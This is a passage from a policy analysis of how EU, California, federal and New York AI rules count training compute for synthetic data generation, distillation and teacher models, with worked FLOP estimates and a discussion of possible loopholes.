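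A mixture-of-experts generator that used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters per token would need a tenth of the operations of a dense model of the same total size. A compute estimate based on the generator's total size, the number companies tend to advertise, can therefore be far too high.

A developer could also estimate this compute from chip records, but the utilisation figures for training don't apply, because chips that generate text spend more of their time waiting for data from memory. Suppose a company used 22 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s to generate text, at 10 percent of their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. That is about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company assumed 50 percent, as the Commission does in its worked examples for training, it would report about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the actual figure.

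### The example project's synthetic data

The company's 400-billion-parameter teacher also writes its synthetic data. To get 1 trillion usable tokens at a yield of 10 percent, it has to write 10 trillion:

2 × (400 × 10^9 parameters) × (10 × 10^12 tokens) = 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The final run took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, only 4.2 × 10^23 of which was for training on the synthetic tokens. The company used 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP of its generation compute on tokens that it discarded.

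Together, generation and the final run take about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If generation counts, the project is over the EU threshold before anyone has considered the teacher's training or the base checkpoint. The result is very sensitive to the yield:

| Yield | Tokens generated | Generation (FLOP) | Generation plus final run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 trillion | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| 10% | 10 trillion | 8.0 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 |
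| 22% | 4.5 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 | 7.9 × 10^24 |
| 100% | 1 trillion | 8.0 × 10^23 | 7.1 × 10^24 |

Counting only these two items, the company must keep at least 22 percent of the generator's output to stay under 10^25. If it instead used a mixture-of-experts generator with 40 billion active parameters, the total would be 7.1 × 10^24 even with the poor yield.

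EU providers have to estimate their total training compute before the large run starts, when they may still be generating data. Suppose a company expects to keep a quarter of the tokens it generates and estimates a total of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so it doesn't notify the Commission. If it then keeps only a tenth, the true total is 50 percent higher than the estimate, which is outside the Commission's 30 percent margin. The company would then have to notify the Commission, perhaps in the middle of the run.

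### What the Commission counts

If a model trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the European Commission counts the forward passes that generated the data, including data the developer discarded. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for all 100 counts because the developer needed all 100 to get those 10. The compute for all 10 trillion tokens in the example project would therefore count. So would the compute for any hidden reasoning and for processing prompts, since both are part of the forward passes that generated the data.

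Counting discarded samples is defensible, but it makes the total an odd measure of capability. Two companies could end up with equally good data, one at a yield of 50 percent and the other at 10 percent because its generator was worse. The second company's count would be five times as high with no gain in the model. But a low yield can also mean that the developer was selective. The best 10 of 100 samples should be better than the first 10, so the compute spent on the other 90 helps improve the data. The yield alone doesn't show which of these happened. The Commission's rule at least can be applied without finding out, while a rule based on data quality could not.

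If a model selects the best samples by scoring every one, the scoring also takes forward passes. The Commission mentions only the passes that generate the data, but scoring contributes to the model's capabilities, so it should count under the general rule. Scoring all 10 trillion tokens with a 400-billion-parameter model would add 8 × 10^24 FLOP. A 10-billion-parameter model would add 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the error of the estimate.

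The Commission exempts two kinds of generation. For example, a provider need not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data "may be indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". A company that collects a few trillion tokens from the web can't trace which models wrote which pages, or how large those models were. But the exemption also covers a public dataset whose front page identifies the model that generated it. Two student models trained on identical data can therefore have training compute totals that differ by 8 × 10^24 FLOP, depending on whether the data was public or private.

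The other exemption, for failed generation experiments, is harder to reconcile with the example of the 100 samples, where the discarded samples count. The difference seems to be whether the discarded data belonged to the pool from which the developer chose. Suppose a company generates 10 billion tokens with each of nine sets of instructions, finds them all useless and then uses a tenth set on a large scale. The first nine are failed experiments, and they come to about 7 × 10^22 FLOP with the example project's generator, so leaving them out changes little. But suppose the company instead generates ten batches of a trillion tokens, each with slightly different instructions, and trains on the best one. If the other nine are failed experiments, generation counts for 8 × 10^23 FLOP. If they are discarded data, it counts for 8 × 10^24. The larger figure fits the Commission's reasoning better, since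 the company needed the other nine to know which batch was best, but a provider could argue for the smaller one.

Compute spent generating synthetic data does not count toward the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which covers only compute used for parameter updates. A model with 2 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens uses about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP and stays below the threshold, even if generating its data with a much larger model took twenty times as much compute.

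### Where the EU rule is hard to apply

A company that wants the public-access exemption could publish its own data. In the example project, it could put the trillion kept tokens on a public website the day before the final run begins. Read literally, the guidelines would then exempt the compute used to generate them, since the Commission sets no minimum time for the data to have been public and doesn't require that someone else published it. The nine trillion discarded tokens probably wouldn't count either, because the rule on discards applies only when the model trains on data that is not public. The project's count would fall from 1.4 × 10^25 to 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP without any change in the model's capabilities.

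The Commission's reason for the exemption doesn't fit this case, since a company can easily distinguish text it generated last month from the rest of the web. A provider that relied on the exemption would risk having the Commission apply the general rule instead. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), which proposes standards for such counts, has a better solution. It would also exclude the compute behind existing open resources, unless the developer itself released them within about the last six months. The period is arbitrary, and a company could wait it out, but half a year is a long time to hold off training on data that competitors are free to use.

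The annex doesn't specify whether "publicly accessible" covers a dataset behind a registration form, one that anyone may buy, or one that the company takes down after training. Publishing a dataset burdens the company and benefits the public, so a regulator might reasonably offer a discount to encourage it. But the Commission gives only the practical reason that outsiders can't identify the data.

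In the EU, the compute used to generate synthetic data counts even if the developer bought the data through another firm's API (a paid service for sending prompts to a model on the firm's computers). The rule depends on what the model trained on, not on who owned the chips. The buyer often doesn't know the size of the model that generated the data, but it knows how many tokens it paid for. That count may be accurate, since sellers often bill for hidden reasoning. *Practical Principles* would let developers estimate the compute behind such purchases.

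The compute can also be estimated very roughly from the price. Suppose the company buys 10 trillion tokens at $2 per million, and chips like the H100 rent for $2 an hour. The $20 million would pay for 10 million chip-hours. If the seller's chips ran at 10 percent of peak speed, generation used 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the project stays just below the EU threshold. At 30 percent, generation used about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold by itself. The estimate is too high if the seller makes a profit and too low if it sells at a loss. A provider can hardly claim that such an estimate is accurate to within 30 percent, but the Commission asks only for the provider's "best judgement", and documenting the assumptions may be all the provider can do.

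Filtering web text produces no synthetic data, so the rule for generated data doesn't apply. Filtering should still count under the Commission's general rule, because developers do it to improve the model. The exemption for auxiliary models covers training the filter but not running it. A classifier with 1 billion parameters that reads 50 trillion tokens takes 10^23 FLOP, less than 2 percent of the example's final run. Developers can also use a full-sized language model to judge each page. A model with 70 billion parameters would take 7 × 10^24 FLOP to read the same tokens, more than the final run. The rescinded US export rule would have excluded such filtering as curation.

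Rollouts, the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, are technically synthetic data. If training uses every rollout once, generating them takes a quarter of the total compute. A 70-billion-parameter model that generated 2 trillion tokens of rollouts would use 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP to generate them and 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP on the updates. If training used only half of the rollouts, generation would take two fifths of the total.

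Rollouts count as training compute whether a provider treats them as private synthetic data or as compute that contributes to capabilities, although the Commission doesn't name them. Failed attempts count too, and the exemption for failed experiments doesn't apply, because reinforcement learning uses failures to make the model less likely to repeat them. Some attempts teach the model nothing, because in many methods the update depends on how an attempt scored compared with others at the same task, and a task that every attempt solves produces no update. Those attempts resemble the 90 discarded samples, because the developer could not have known in advance which tasks would be too easy.

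A developer may also use one synthetic dataset for several models. The Commission has no rule for dividing the compute between them, and the plain reading is that each model's total includes all of it. If the company in the example trains five models on the same trillion tokens, each total includes the full 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the five together include 4 × 10^25 FLOP of generation, five times what was actually used. Counting the full amount for each model is reasonable because the threshold applies to each model separately, and each learned from the whole dataset. Dividing the compute would give each model 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and bring all five below the threshold. Each model's total would also fall whenever the company trained another model on the same data.

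Under full counting, even a billion-parameter model that runs on a phone can reach 10^25 FLOP from its synthetic data alone. With the example's generator and yield, each kept token takes 8 × 10^12 FLOP to generate, so any model trained on 1.25 trillion of them reaches that total. Its provider would have to notify the Commission, but could contest the presumption of systemic risk and would have a good chance of succeeding.

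Whether the compute counts may also depend on the purpose of the data. Developers generate examples of a model refusing dangerous requests and train on them to make it safer. *Practical Principles* would exclude activities undertaken only to reduce risks to society. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data makes no exception for purpose, but its general rule concerns compute that contributes to capabilities, and learning to refuse arguably does not. The amount of safety data is probably small next to pre-training data. If it grew, the exclusion in *Practical Principles* would be hard to enforce, because the same examples may also teach a model to follow instructions more carefully.

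Outsiders would find any of these counts hard to check, because the training set contains only the tokens that were kept. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must keep technical documentation on their training data, computational resources and energy consumption, and the AI Office can ask for it. Energy use well above what the reported compute would require might be a sign of uncounted generation. The itemised accounts that *Practical Principles* recommends would be more direct evidence, particularly if they separately listed the generator, the number of tokens generated and the share kept.

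### Readings of the California and federal texts

The sentence on what compute to include in the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) is best read as leaving out compute spent generating synthetic data. SB 53 defines a model weight as a parameter "that is adjusted through training", which supports this narrow reading. If training is what adjusts the weights, then generating text for a later model is not training it. The legislature also found that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and a small model trained on data that took a lot of compute to generate might well belong to one.

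There are also arguments for counting this compute under California's law. The basic test is whether a model "was trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and a court could find that a model trained on a trillion generated tokens was trained using the operations that generated them. The legislature wanted to track the frontier of AI research, which a developer could reach partly through better data. The state's technology department also has to consider international standards when it recommends changes to the definitions, so the Commission's approach could become an argument for revising California's. For now, none of these arguments seems strong enough to overcome the law's wording.

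The two readings can produce opposite results. A developer that used 7 × 10^25 operations on the final run and 4 × 10^25 on synthetic data has a frontier model only if generation counts. The choice doesn't affect the example project, whose final run and synthetic data together come to a seventh of California's threshold.

Reinforcement learning is different because SB 53 names it. Writing attempts is part of reinforcement learning, so the forward passes should count even though they change no weights. Whether compute counts can therefore depend on whether a process is called reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer has its own model write 100 answers to each of a million questions, keeps the best 10 for each question and fine-tunes on those. If it repeats the cycle many times, most researchers would call it a simple form of reinforcement learning, and the compute spent writing the answers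 counts. If it runs the cycle only once, the same operations look like synthetic data generation followed by fine-tuning, and the developer could leave that compute out.

SB 53 also gives less support than the EU rule for counting the compute behind purchased data, because it refers to computing power that the developer itself uses. Even if "training" is read broadly, it would be hard to describe a seller's computation on its own chips as compute that the buyer used.

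*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposed rule from the U.S. Department of Commerce, applied to training runs in which "an AI model learns from data". Its list of techniques was open-ended, which can be used to argue that compute spent generating synthetic data counts. The argument is strongest when the generator writes each batch just before the student trains on it, because generation and training could then be a single process by which the student learns. It fails if the generator finished months earlier, because no model was learning at the time. A company could therefore have reduced its reportable total by generating the data earlier, even if it performed exactly the same operations.

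Under the proposal, generating synthetic data could not have triggered a report on its own, but the U.S. Department of Commerce might still have learned about it from a company that was already reporting. Once a company had notified the department of a large training run, the department would have sent it questions about "training, developing, or producing" powerful models, a phrase broad enough to include how the company made its training data.

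### How large the cost is in practice

Outsiders can rarely work out how much compute went into generating a particular model's synthetic data. They would need to know the generator's active parameter count, how many tokens it generated and what share the developer kept. A company that discloses how many synthetic tokens its model trained on gives only part of this information, and outsiders have to guess the size of a closed generator.

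Denain and Wu's estimates of how companies divide their compute spending give a loose upper limit on spending on synthetic data, which is only part of the spending outside the final training runs. To match the final runs, synthetic data would have had to take about 11 percent of that other spending at OpenAI, 30 percent at MiniMax and 14 percent at Z.ai. Those shares are plausible, at least for OpenAI and Z.ai, but the estimates don't separate synthetic data from experiments and unreleased models, so they can't confirm them. Even with equal spending, generating the data would have used fewer operations than the final runs, because generation uses chips less efficiently than training.

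Epoch AI lists synthetic data generation among the methods that can use significant compute and improve capabilities but often go uncounted under current rules. This is a judgement about the field and doesn't include an estimate of the compute used to generate any model's synthetic data.

The cost formula shows how wide the range could be. Multiplying the earlier ratio by the synthetic share of the training data gives the cost of generation relative to the final run. The combinations below are invented and don't describe any particular company's models:

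| Synthetic share of training tokens | Generator size relative to student | Yield | Generation relative to final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Same size | 80% | 2% |
| 5% | 3 times | 50% | 10% |
| 7% (the example project) | 5.7 times | 10% | 127% |
| 30% | 10 times | 20% | 500% |

In the top row, generation compute falls within the Commission's margin of error, so leaving it out would not be very misleading. In the bottom row, a count limited to the final run would miss five sixths of the compute. A student trained mostly on lightly filtered text from a small generator belongs near the top, while a small student trained on the output of a far larger model, with most of that output thrown away, belongs near the bottom. The second arrangement suits a company that wants a cheap model that performs like an expensive one. A threshold based on the final run is most likely to miss that kind of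 model, and developers of such models have the most to gain from how they classify generation compute.

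## Compute spent training the teacher model

The example project's teacher used 8 × 10^24 FLOP to generate synthetic data, and the company had used four and a half times as much to train it. The European Commission counts the compute used for generation toward the student's total but lets the provider leave out the compute used to train the teacher, although much of the student's ability may come from that training.

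### How a student learns from a teacher

In the simplest kind of distillation, the developer sends prompts to the teacher, throws out the bad answers and trains the student on the rest, just as it would on text written by people. The training target at each position is the single token the teacher sampled. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights for this, so it can buy the answers through an API.

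A developer that runs the teacher on its own chips can use more of the teacher's output than the sampled text. A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program then draws one. Suppose the teacher is given "The capital of Australia is" and assigns 0.90 to Canberra, 0.08 to Sydney and 0.02 to Melbourne, treating each name as one token. A student trained on sampled text will usually see only "Canberra", while one trained on the probabilities also learns that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne.

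Training then reduces this loss, summed over the vocabulary:

loss = −Σ (teacher's probability × ln of student's probability).

If the student assigns 0.50 to Canberra, 0.40 to Sydney and 0.10 to Melbourne, its loss is 0.74. The lowest loss it can reach is 0.38, when its probabilities equal the teacher's. Each training step changes the student's score for a token in proportion to the gap between the teacher's probability and its own, so Canberra's score rises in proportion to 0.40, while Sydney's falls in proportion to 0.32 and Melbourne's to 0.08. Training on sampled text uses the same calculation but gives the drawn token probability 1 and all others 0. The average correction over many draws is the same, but the student needs many examples to get that average. Training on the teacher's probabilities gives the student the average correction in one pass, so it can learn more from each token.

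The drawback is that the teacher's full output takes up a lot of storage. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the output for a trillion tokens fills 200 petabytes. A developer can instead save only the few most likely tokens at each position, or run the teacher alongside the student without saving its output.

A company can also train the teacher and the student together on the same batches of text. The teacher's forward pass produces probabilities for the next token. The training program compares these with the actual next token to update the teacher, and it also trains the student to match them. Early on, the student is imitating a teacher that predicts poorly, but both improve as training continues.

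### Training the teacher and running it

The example project's teacher is a dense model with 400 billion parameters, and the company trained it on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (400 × 10^9 parameters) × (15 × 10^12 tokens) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

Training the teacher took 5.7 times the compute of the final run, because the teacher has 5.7 times as many parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens. That is 3.6 times the EU threshold and about a third of California's. A mixture-of-experts teacher with 40 billion active parameters would have taken 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The final run is 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP below the EU threshold, so the two together would have stayed just under it.

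The company pays for the teacher's training once, however much or little the student learns from it. Running the teacher costs more with every token. How much more depends on the kind of distillation:

| Kind of distillation | Teacher's compute while teaching | With the example project's teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled text | 2 operations per parameter for each token generated | 8 × 10^24 FLOP for 10 trillion tokens |
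| Probabilities for existing text | 2 operations per parameter for each token read | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for 15 trillion tokens |
| Teacher and student trained together | Nothing beyond the teacher's own training | The student reuses forward passes worth 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

The example project uses only sampled text, so the other two rows are variations on it. If the teacher saved its probabilities while generating the synthetic data, the student could also learn from those without further forward passes by the teacher.

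### What the EU rule leaves out

The European Commission lists "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation", meaning teacher models, among the compute that a provider need not include. The example project can therefore leave the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP out of its cumulative total. The teacher's training doesn't count toward the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP either, because it updates none of the student's parameters.

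The Commission adds in brackets that this holds "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". A model can be its own teacher, for example when a developer trains it further on the best of its own answers. Read literally, the bracketed wording would let the developer leave out the model's entire pre-training, since that was the training of a parent model. A developer could then exclude almost any amount of compute by adding one round of self-distillation at the end.

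The Commission is very unlikely to have meant to exclude a model's pre-training compute just because the model later served as a teacher, since the same annex requires providers to include any compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. The sensible reading is that pre-training counts once, because it set the model's weights, and isn't counted again for the model's role as a teacher. The wording would be clearer if the exclusion applied only to compute that contributes solely through teaching.

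#### Passes that only score existing text

The Commission's rule on synthetic data covers the forward passes used to generate it. That rule doesn't obviously apply when a teacher only supplies probabilities for existing text, because the teacher generates no new text. But the general rule does apply, because the student learns from those probabilities, and the exclusion covers only the compute used to train the teacher. A provider should therefore count these passes, although the Commission doesn't say so explicitly.

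In the example project, the teacher's scoring passes would matter more than the synthetic data. If the teacher scored all 15 trillion tokens of the final run, those passes alone would exceed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Without any synthetic data, the teacher could score about 4.6 trillion tokens before the project's total reached the threshold.

The answer is less clear when the two models are trained together. The teacher's forward passes are then part of training a parent model, whose compute the provider may leave out, but they also produce the student's targets, which contribute to its capabilities. A provider reports 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the student if it assigns these passes to the teacher, and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP if it assigns them to the student. There is an argument for the lower figure, because joint training saves the 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP that a finished teacher would need to process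 the text again.

#### Reward models and other auxiliary models

The Commission treats auxiliary models, such as reward models, much as it treats teachers, excluding the compute spent training them but not the compute spent running them. A reward model, like a teacher, produces a signal that the trained model learns from, but it gives one score for a whole attempt instead of a probability for every possible token.

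Training a reward model, which is the excluded part, can take less compute than using it. Suppose the company copies a 70-billion-parameter model and trains the copy on 100 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, which people have rated. That takes 4.2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1 percent of the example's final run. Scoring 2 trillion tokens of attempts with the finished reward model takes 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly seven times as much. The training compute is much larger if it includes pre-training the model that the company copied. The company may leave that out as well, unless the model in training comes from the same pre-training run, which then counts anyway.

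The Commission also says the exclusion applies to auxiliary models even when the auxiliary model and the concerned model are the same. Some developers train one network both to produce text and to predict how well an attempt will turn out. Updating the shared parameters changes the model, so the compute used for those updates should count, for the same reason that pre-training compute counts in self-distillation.

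### How the exclusion entered the guidelines

The European Commission's draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (April 2025), counts only activities that are part of the model's training or directly feed into it, and gives synthetic data generation as an example of the latter. *Practical Principles* says the draft also counts the teacher models used in distillation, but the draft mentions neither teachers nor distillation.

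The draft could be read as either counting or excluding the compute spent training a teacher model. A teacher's outputs feed directly into the student's training, but the teacher's own training contributes only indirectly. The draft also left out activities before the large pre-training run, such as research and small test runs, and developers usually train the teacher before that run starts. But timing can't have been the only test, because developers often generate synthetic data before the run too. The closest thing to a rule on earlier models was a sentence that counts the training of models whose parameters go into the new one, which doesn't fit a student with its own weights.

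In April 2025 the Commission had not addressed the compute spent training a parent (teacher) model, but by July it had explicitly excluded it. The Commission says it took account of the consultation and of advice from outside experts. It gives no reason for this exclusion, though it does give one for excluding publicly accessible synthetic data. Orrick notes that the final version added examples of compute that providers need not count, but its comparison doesn't discuss parent models.

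In its summary of the final guidelines, the law firm DLA Piper writes that the compute count for a distilled or quantised version of a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP must include the compute used to create the original. This is right for quantised versions, because quantisation stores the same weights in a less precise format and the pre-training that set them still counts, but it conflicts with the Commission's list for distilled versions.

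This reading may come from a passage in the guidelines where the European Commission names distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The Commission therefore treats everything a provider develops downstream of a large pre-training run as the same model. If a company makes a small student from its own teacher with only a short training run, a regulator could say that the student is a later version of the teacher and count the teacher's training as the student's own. That argument doesn't work for the example project's student, because its 15-trillion-token final run is a large training run in its own right and its weights don't come from the teacher. It also doesn't work for a student that another company makes by buying the teacher's answers.

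### The argument for counting the teacher

The case for including a teacher's training has four premises:

1. A compute threshold is there to pick out models that may be dangerously capable.
2. A student with a good teacher reaches a given level of capability with much less training compute of its own.
3. Part of the student's capability therefore comes from the compute that trained the teacher.
4. A count that leaves this out can put the student below the threshold when an equally capable model trained from scratch would be above it.

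If all four premises hold, the rule should either count the teacher's training compute or compensate for leaving it out. Few supporters of compute thresholds would reject premise 1, so the argument depends mostly on the size of the saving in premise 2.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, put the saving at up to about ten times. They also consider two related techniques from reinforcement learning: kickstarting, in which a new agent learns a task with help from trained ones and may end up better than they are, and reincarnation, which reuses earlier agents to speed up the training of a new one. They draw on these results:

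| System or technique | What the figure compares | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLLM | Compute that distilled and ordinary language models need for the same performance | 60% less, or 2.5 times |
| Orca (13 billion parameters) | Student's compute with ChatGPT's | 10 times |
| TinyBERT | Student's size with its teacher's | 7.5 times |
| DistilBERT | Student's size with its teacher's | 40% smaller, or 1.7 times |
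| MiniMA | Student's compute with that of its teacher, LLaMA2-7B | 50 times |
| Kickstarting | Training steps to match an agent trained from scratch | 9.6 times |
| Reincarnation | Compute to match an earlier agent, or to surpass it | 10 to 15 times, or 2 to 5 times |

The argument depends on how much compute a student saves in reaching the same capability, and only some of these figures measure that. TinyBERT, DistilBERT, Orca and MiniMA show that a student can be smaller than its teacher or use less compute, but this proves little unless the two perform about equally well. Pistillo and Villalobos start from students ten times smaller than their teachers and state as an assumption that students can match their teachers with a tenth of the compute.

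Kickstarting and reincarnation do make comparisons at equal performance, but only for reinforcement-learning agents, which differ greatly from language models. MiniLLM's factor of 2.5 is therefore the best evidence in the list for language models. Pistillo and Villalobos caution that the experiments behind such estimates were not designed to measure compute savings. All the models in the list are also small or old by current standards, so the saving for a frontier teacher and a large student could be larger or smaller than these estimates.

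Pistillo and Villalobos use "adjusted compute" for the amount that a developer would have needed to reach the same performance from scratch. In the example project, the final run took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so any saving above a factor of 1.6 puts the student's adjusted compute over the EU threshold. Even the smaller factor, 2.5, would put it at about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A factor of ten would put it at 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the teacher took to train. That seems too high for a student that only imitates its teacher, and is a reason to doubt that the factor of ten applies to a student this large.

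Distillation reduces only the student's compute. A developer that trains a teacher for a single student may use far more compute in total than if it had trained the student alone, as the example project does. Distillation saves compute overall only if the teacher already exists or serves other purposes. It therefore suits companies that want to avoid a threshold and already have a large model or can buy answers from one.

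A different objection to premise 4 is that better chips, cleaner data and improved training methods also let developers build more capable models with the same number of operations, yet nobody proposes adding the compute behind that research to each model's total. Regulators can respond to such gains by lowering the threshold or, in the EU, by designating a capable model that falls below it. The reply is that a better training method, once published, helps every developer equally, so one lower threshold can account for it. Distillation helps only developers with access to a strong teacher, and a threshold low enough to cover their student models would also cover weaker models trained without a teacher.

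Pistillo and Villalobos offer two ways to compensate for the compute that distillation saves without adding the teacher's compute to the student's. The first is to apply the threshold's duties to students of any size if their teacher is above the threshold. The second is to divide the threshold for distilled models by the assumed saving, which would make it 10^24 FLOP in the EU. Either would cover the example project's student. Under the second option, a regulator doesn't need to know anything about the teacher, but a developer that took only a small part of its training data from a teacher would get the same tenfold reduction as one that took nearly all of it.

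### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

*Practical Principles* gives DeepSeek-V3 as its main example of the loophole. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model R1 the following month. According to *Practical Principles*, DeepSeek made V3 partly by distilling R1, the more powerful model, and V3's widely quoted $6 million budget leaves out the cost of training R1. This made the project look far cheaper than it was.

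V3 and R1 each contributed to the other's training, which was possible because each name covers several sets of weights. Pre-training produced the V3 base model, and R1's reinforcement learning started from that model's weights. Fine-tuning later turned the base model into the released V3 and could use answers from an early internal version of R1.

The omission is smaller than it sounds because the $6 million budget includes V3's pre-training, which accounts for most of the compute behind R1. The budget excludes the reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI and its co-writers put at about a fifth of pre-training for R1-Zero, R1's sibling. That would add roughly $1 million. If the early version of R1 started from an older base model, a full count would also include that model's pre-training, and the omission would be larger. Experiments and abandoned runs probably leave a bigger gap, since a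 budget for one training run excludes them whether or not the developer used distillation.

The EU's lifecycle and parent-model rules also conflict in this case. One company developed V3 and R1 from the same large pre-training run, so the Commission would treat them as one model. Under the lifecycle rule, the reinforcement learning that produced R1 counts because it is part of that model's development. But the provider may leave it out under the parent-model rule, because the teacher it trained is the same model as the one concerned.

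V3 and R1 fall under the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP whichever rule applies. At $2 per chip-hour, $6 million pays for 3 million chip-hours. On chips with the H100's peak speed, running at 30 to 50 percent of it, that is between 3.2 × 10^24 and 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Another fifth for reinforcement learning brings the total to at most 6.4 × 10^24. A company that went through the same cycle with a pre-training run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would need to know which rule applies, because another fifth would put its total over the threshold.

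### Shared teachers, bought answers and hidden teachers

One objection to counting the teacher's compute is that one teacher can train many students. If the teacher in the example trained five students and its full training compute were counted toward each, the five totals would together include 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP for a teacher that took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

Counting the same compute for several models isn't in itself a good reason to leave it out, since the Commission appears to count shared synthetic data in full for every model trained on it. But the compute for generating data grows with the amount generated, so it gives some indication of how much help a student received. The teacher's training compute is the same whether the student learned from a page of answers or a trillion tokens. A 1-billion-parameter student trained on 1 trillion tokens uses 6 × 10^21 FLOP of its own. Adding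 the teacher's training compute brings the total to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, almost the same as for a student that used a hundred times as much compute of its own, so the total would reveal almost nothing about the student.

A rule that counted the teacher's compute would need either a minimum amount of distillation, below which none of that compute counts, or a way to decide what fraction of it to count. The fraction could simply be the proportion of training tokens that came from the teacher, but a small amount of distilled data late in training can matter more than a large amount early on.

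Another objection is that a company that buys a teacher's answers can't know how much compute was used to train the teacher. It can roughly estimate the compute used to generate the answers from the number of tokens and the price, but the price is of very little help in estimating training compute, because a seller spreads the cost of training over all its customers and may not try to recover it at all.

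The objection is weaker against a rule that depends only on whether the teacher is over the threshold. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a buyer could look up a teacher that is on the EU market. Sellers could also state in their contracts whether their model is over the threshold, without giving the exact figure. Companies that collect answers from another firm's model in breach of its terms would presumably not report doing so, but they would be just as unlikely to report an accurate compute total.

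The most practical reply to the loophole argument is that a large teacher is itself subject to regulation. The example project's teacher alone exceeds the EU threshold, so a company offering it to customers in the EU would have to evaluate it and reduce its risks. Whoever assessed the teacher would learn a good deal about what its students might be able to do.

Knowledge about the teacher doesn't make the student safe. The student has its own weights, and its developer may select training examples on subjects where the teacher is dangerous, or leave out examples in which the teacher refuses a request. The teacher's developer can't assess a student that someone else will make. A company that makes both could assess the student cheaply, but it has no duty to do so when the student is under the threshold.

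The reply fails more clearly if the company never releases the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" model, where a developer trains a teacher above the threshold, keeps it in-house and sells only a student that stays below it. They note that the plan's success depends on how closely regulators check compute reports and whether regulators look for models that a company doesn't deploy externally.

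#### The unreleased teacher in the EU

EU duties apply once a company places a model on the market. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. This example is another addition since the consultation draft.

Making a student may or may not be an essential internal process. The company couldn't have offered its product without the teacher, which favours counting it as one. But the company has no further use for the teacher once the student is finished, and customers don't depend on the teacher when they use the product. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and distillation looks a lot like development.

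Recital 97 supports the opposite conclusion. It says the duties shouldn't apply to purely internal use, but adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". That is the best argument for covering an unreleased teacher, but it appears only in a recital, and it isn't clear who would owe the duty if the company never becomes a provider of the teacher. The Commission could settle the question by including a teacher used to build a commercial model among its examples.

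The company in the example project could thus reasonably argue that its teacher's 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP trigger no duties, because they don't count toward the student and the teacher is not on the market. The synthetic data still pushes the student over the threshold, to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. With a better yield, the student would stay under the threshold, and the EU's systemic-risk duties might then apply to neither model unless the Commission designated the student.

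#### The unreleased teacher in California

SB 53 depends less on release, because it applies to companies that train frontier models. A company that trains a teacher with 1.2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer even if it never releases the model. Large developers must also publish a risk framework that covers internal use of their frontier models, including unreleased teachers.

If the student stays under 10^26 operations, it is not a frontier model under SB 53, and the company has no duty to publish information about it on release. The company's general framework might cover risks that arise from distilling the teacher, but the law doesn't require a separate assessment of the student. A company that only buys answers from someone else's teacher has no duties under SB 53 unless it trains a frontier model of its own.

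The distinction between developer and model doesn't matter in practice for the example project, because even the teacher was trained with well under 10^26 operations. California's approach closes part of the gap for the largest companies, but it doesn't address a teacher trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

### New York's distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first version of the RAISE Act, counted a model below the main threshold as a frontier model if a developer produced it "by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" at a compute cost above $5 million. The legislature later dropped this rule.

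The clause didn't add the teacher's operations to the student's. Instead, the student inherited the teacher's legal status, as in the first proposal by Pistillo and Villalobos, but small students were exempt if their training cost less than a set minimum. Like the act's main cost condition, the minimum covered only the final run, so a developer didn't have to estimate the cost of training the teacher. At $2 per chip-hour and the same chip speeds as before, $5 million buys between 2.7 × 10^24 and 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The example project's final run would cost about $7 million to $12 million, which is above the minimum, but its teacher is too small to be a frontier model.

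The act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". The definition covered both sampled text and probabilities, which avoided having to decide whether generated text counts as distillation or synthetic data. But a developer could argue that its student was clearly weaker than the teacher, so it was not a product of distillation. Settling that would require capability tests, which a compute threshold is supposed to avoid at the first stage.

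The clause also covered only one generation of distillation, because the teacher had to qualify by its own compute and cost. A student's student was therefore not covered, even if the first student was a frontier model. Kickstarting would probably not have been covered either, because it is a form of reinforcement learning and the definition covers only supervised learning.

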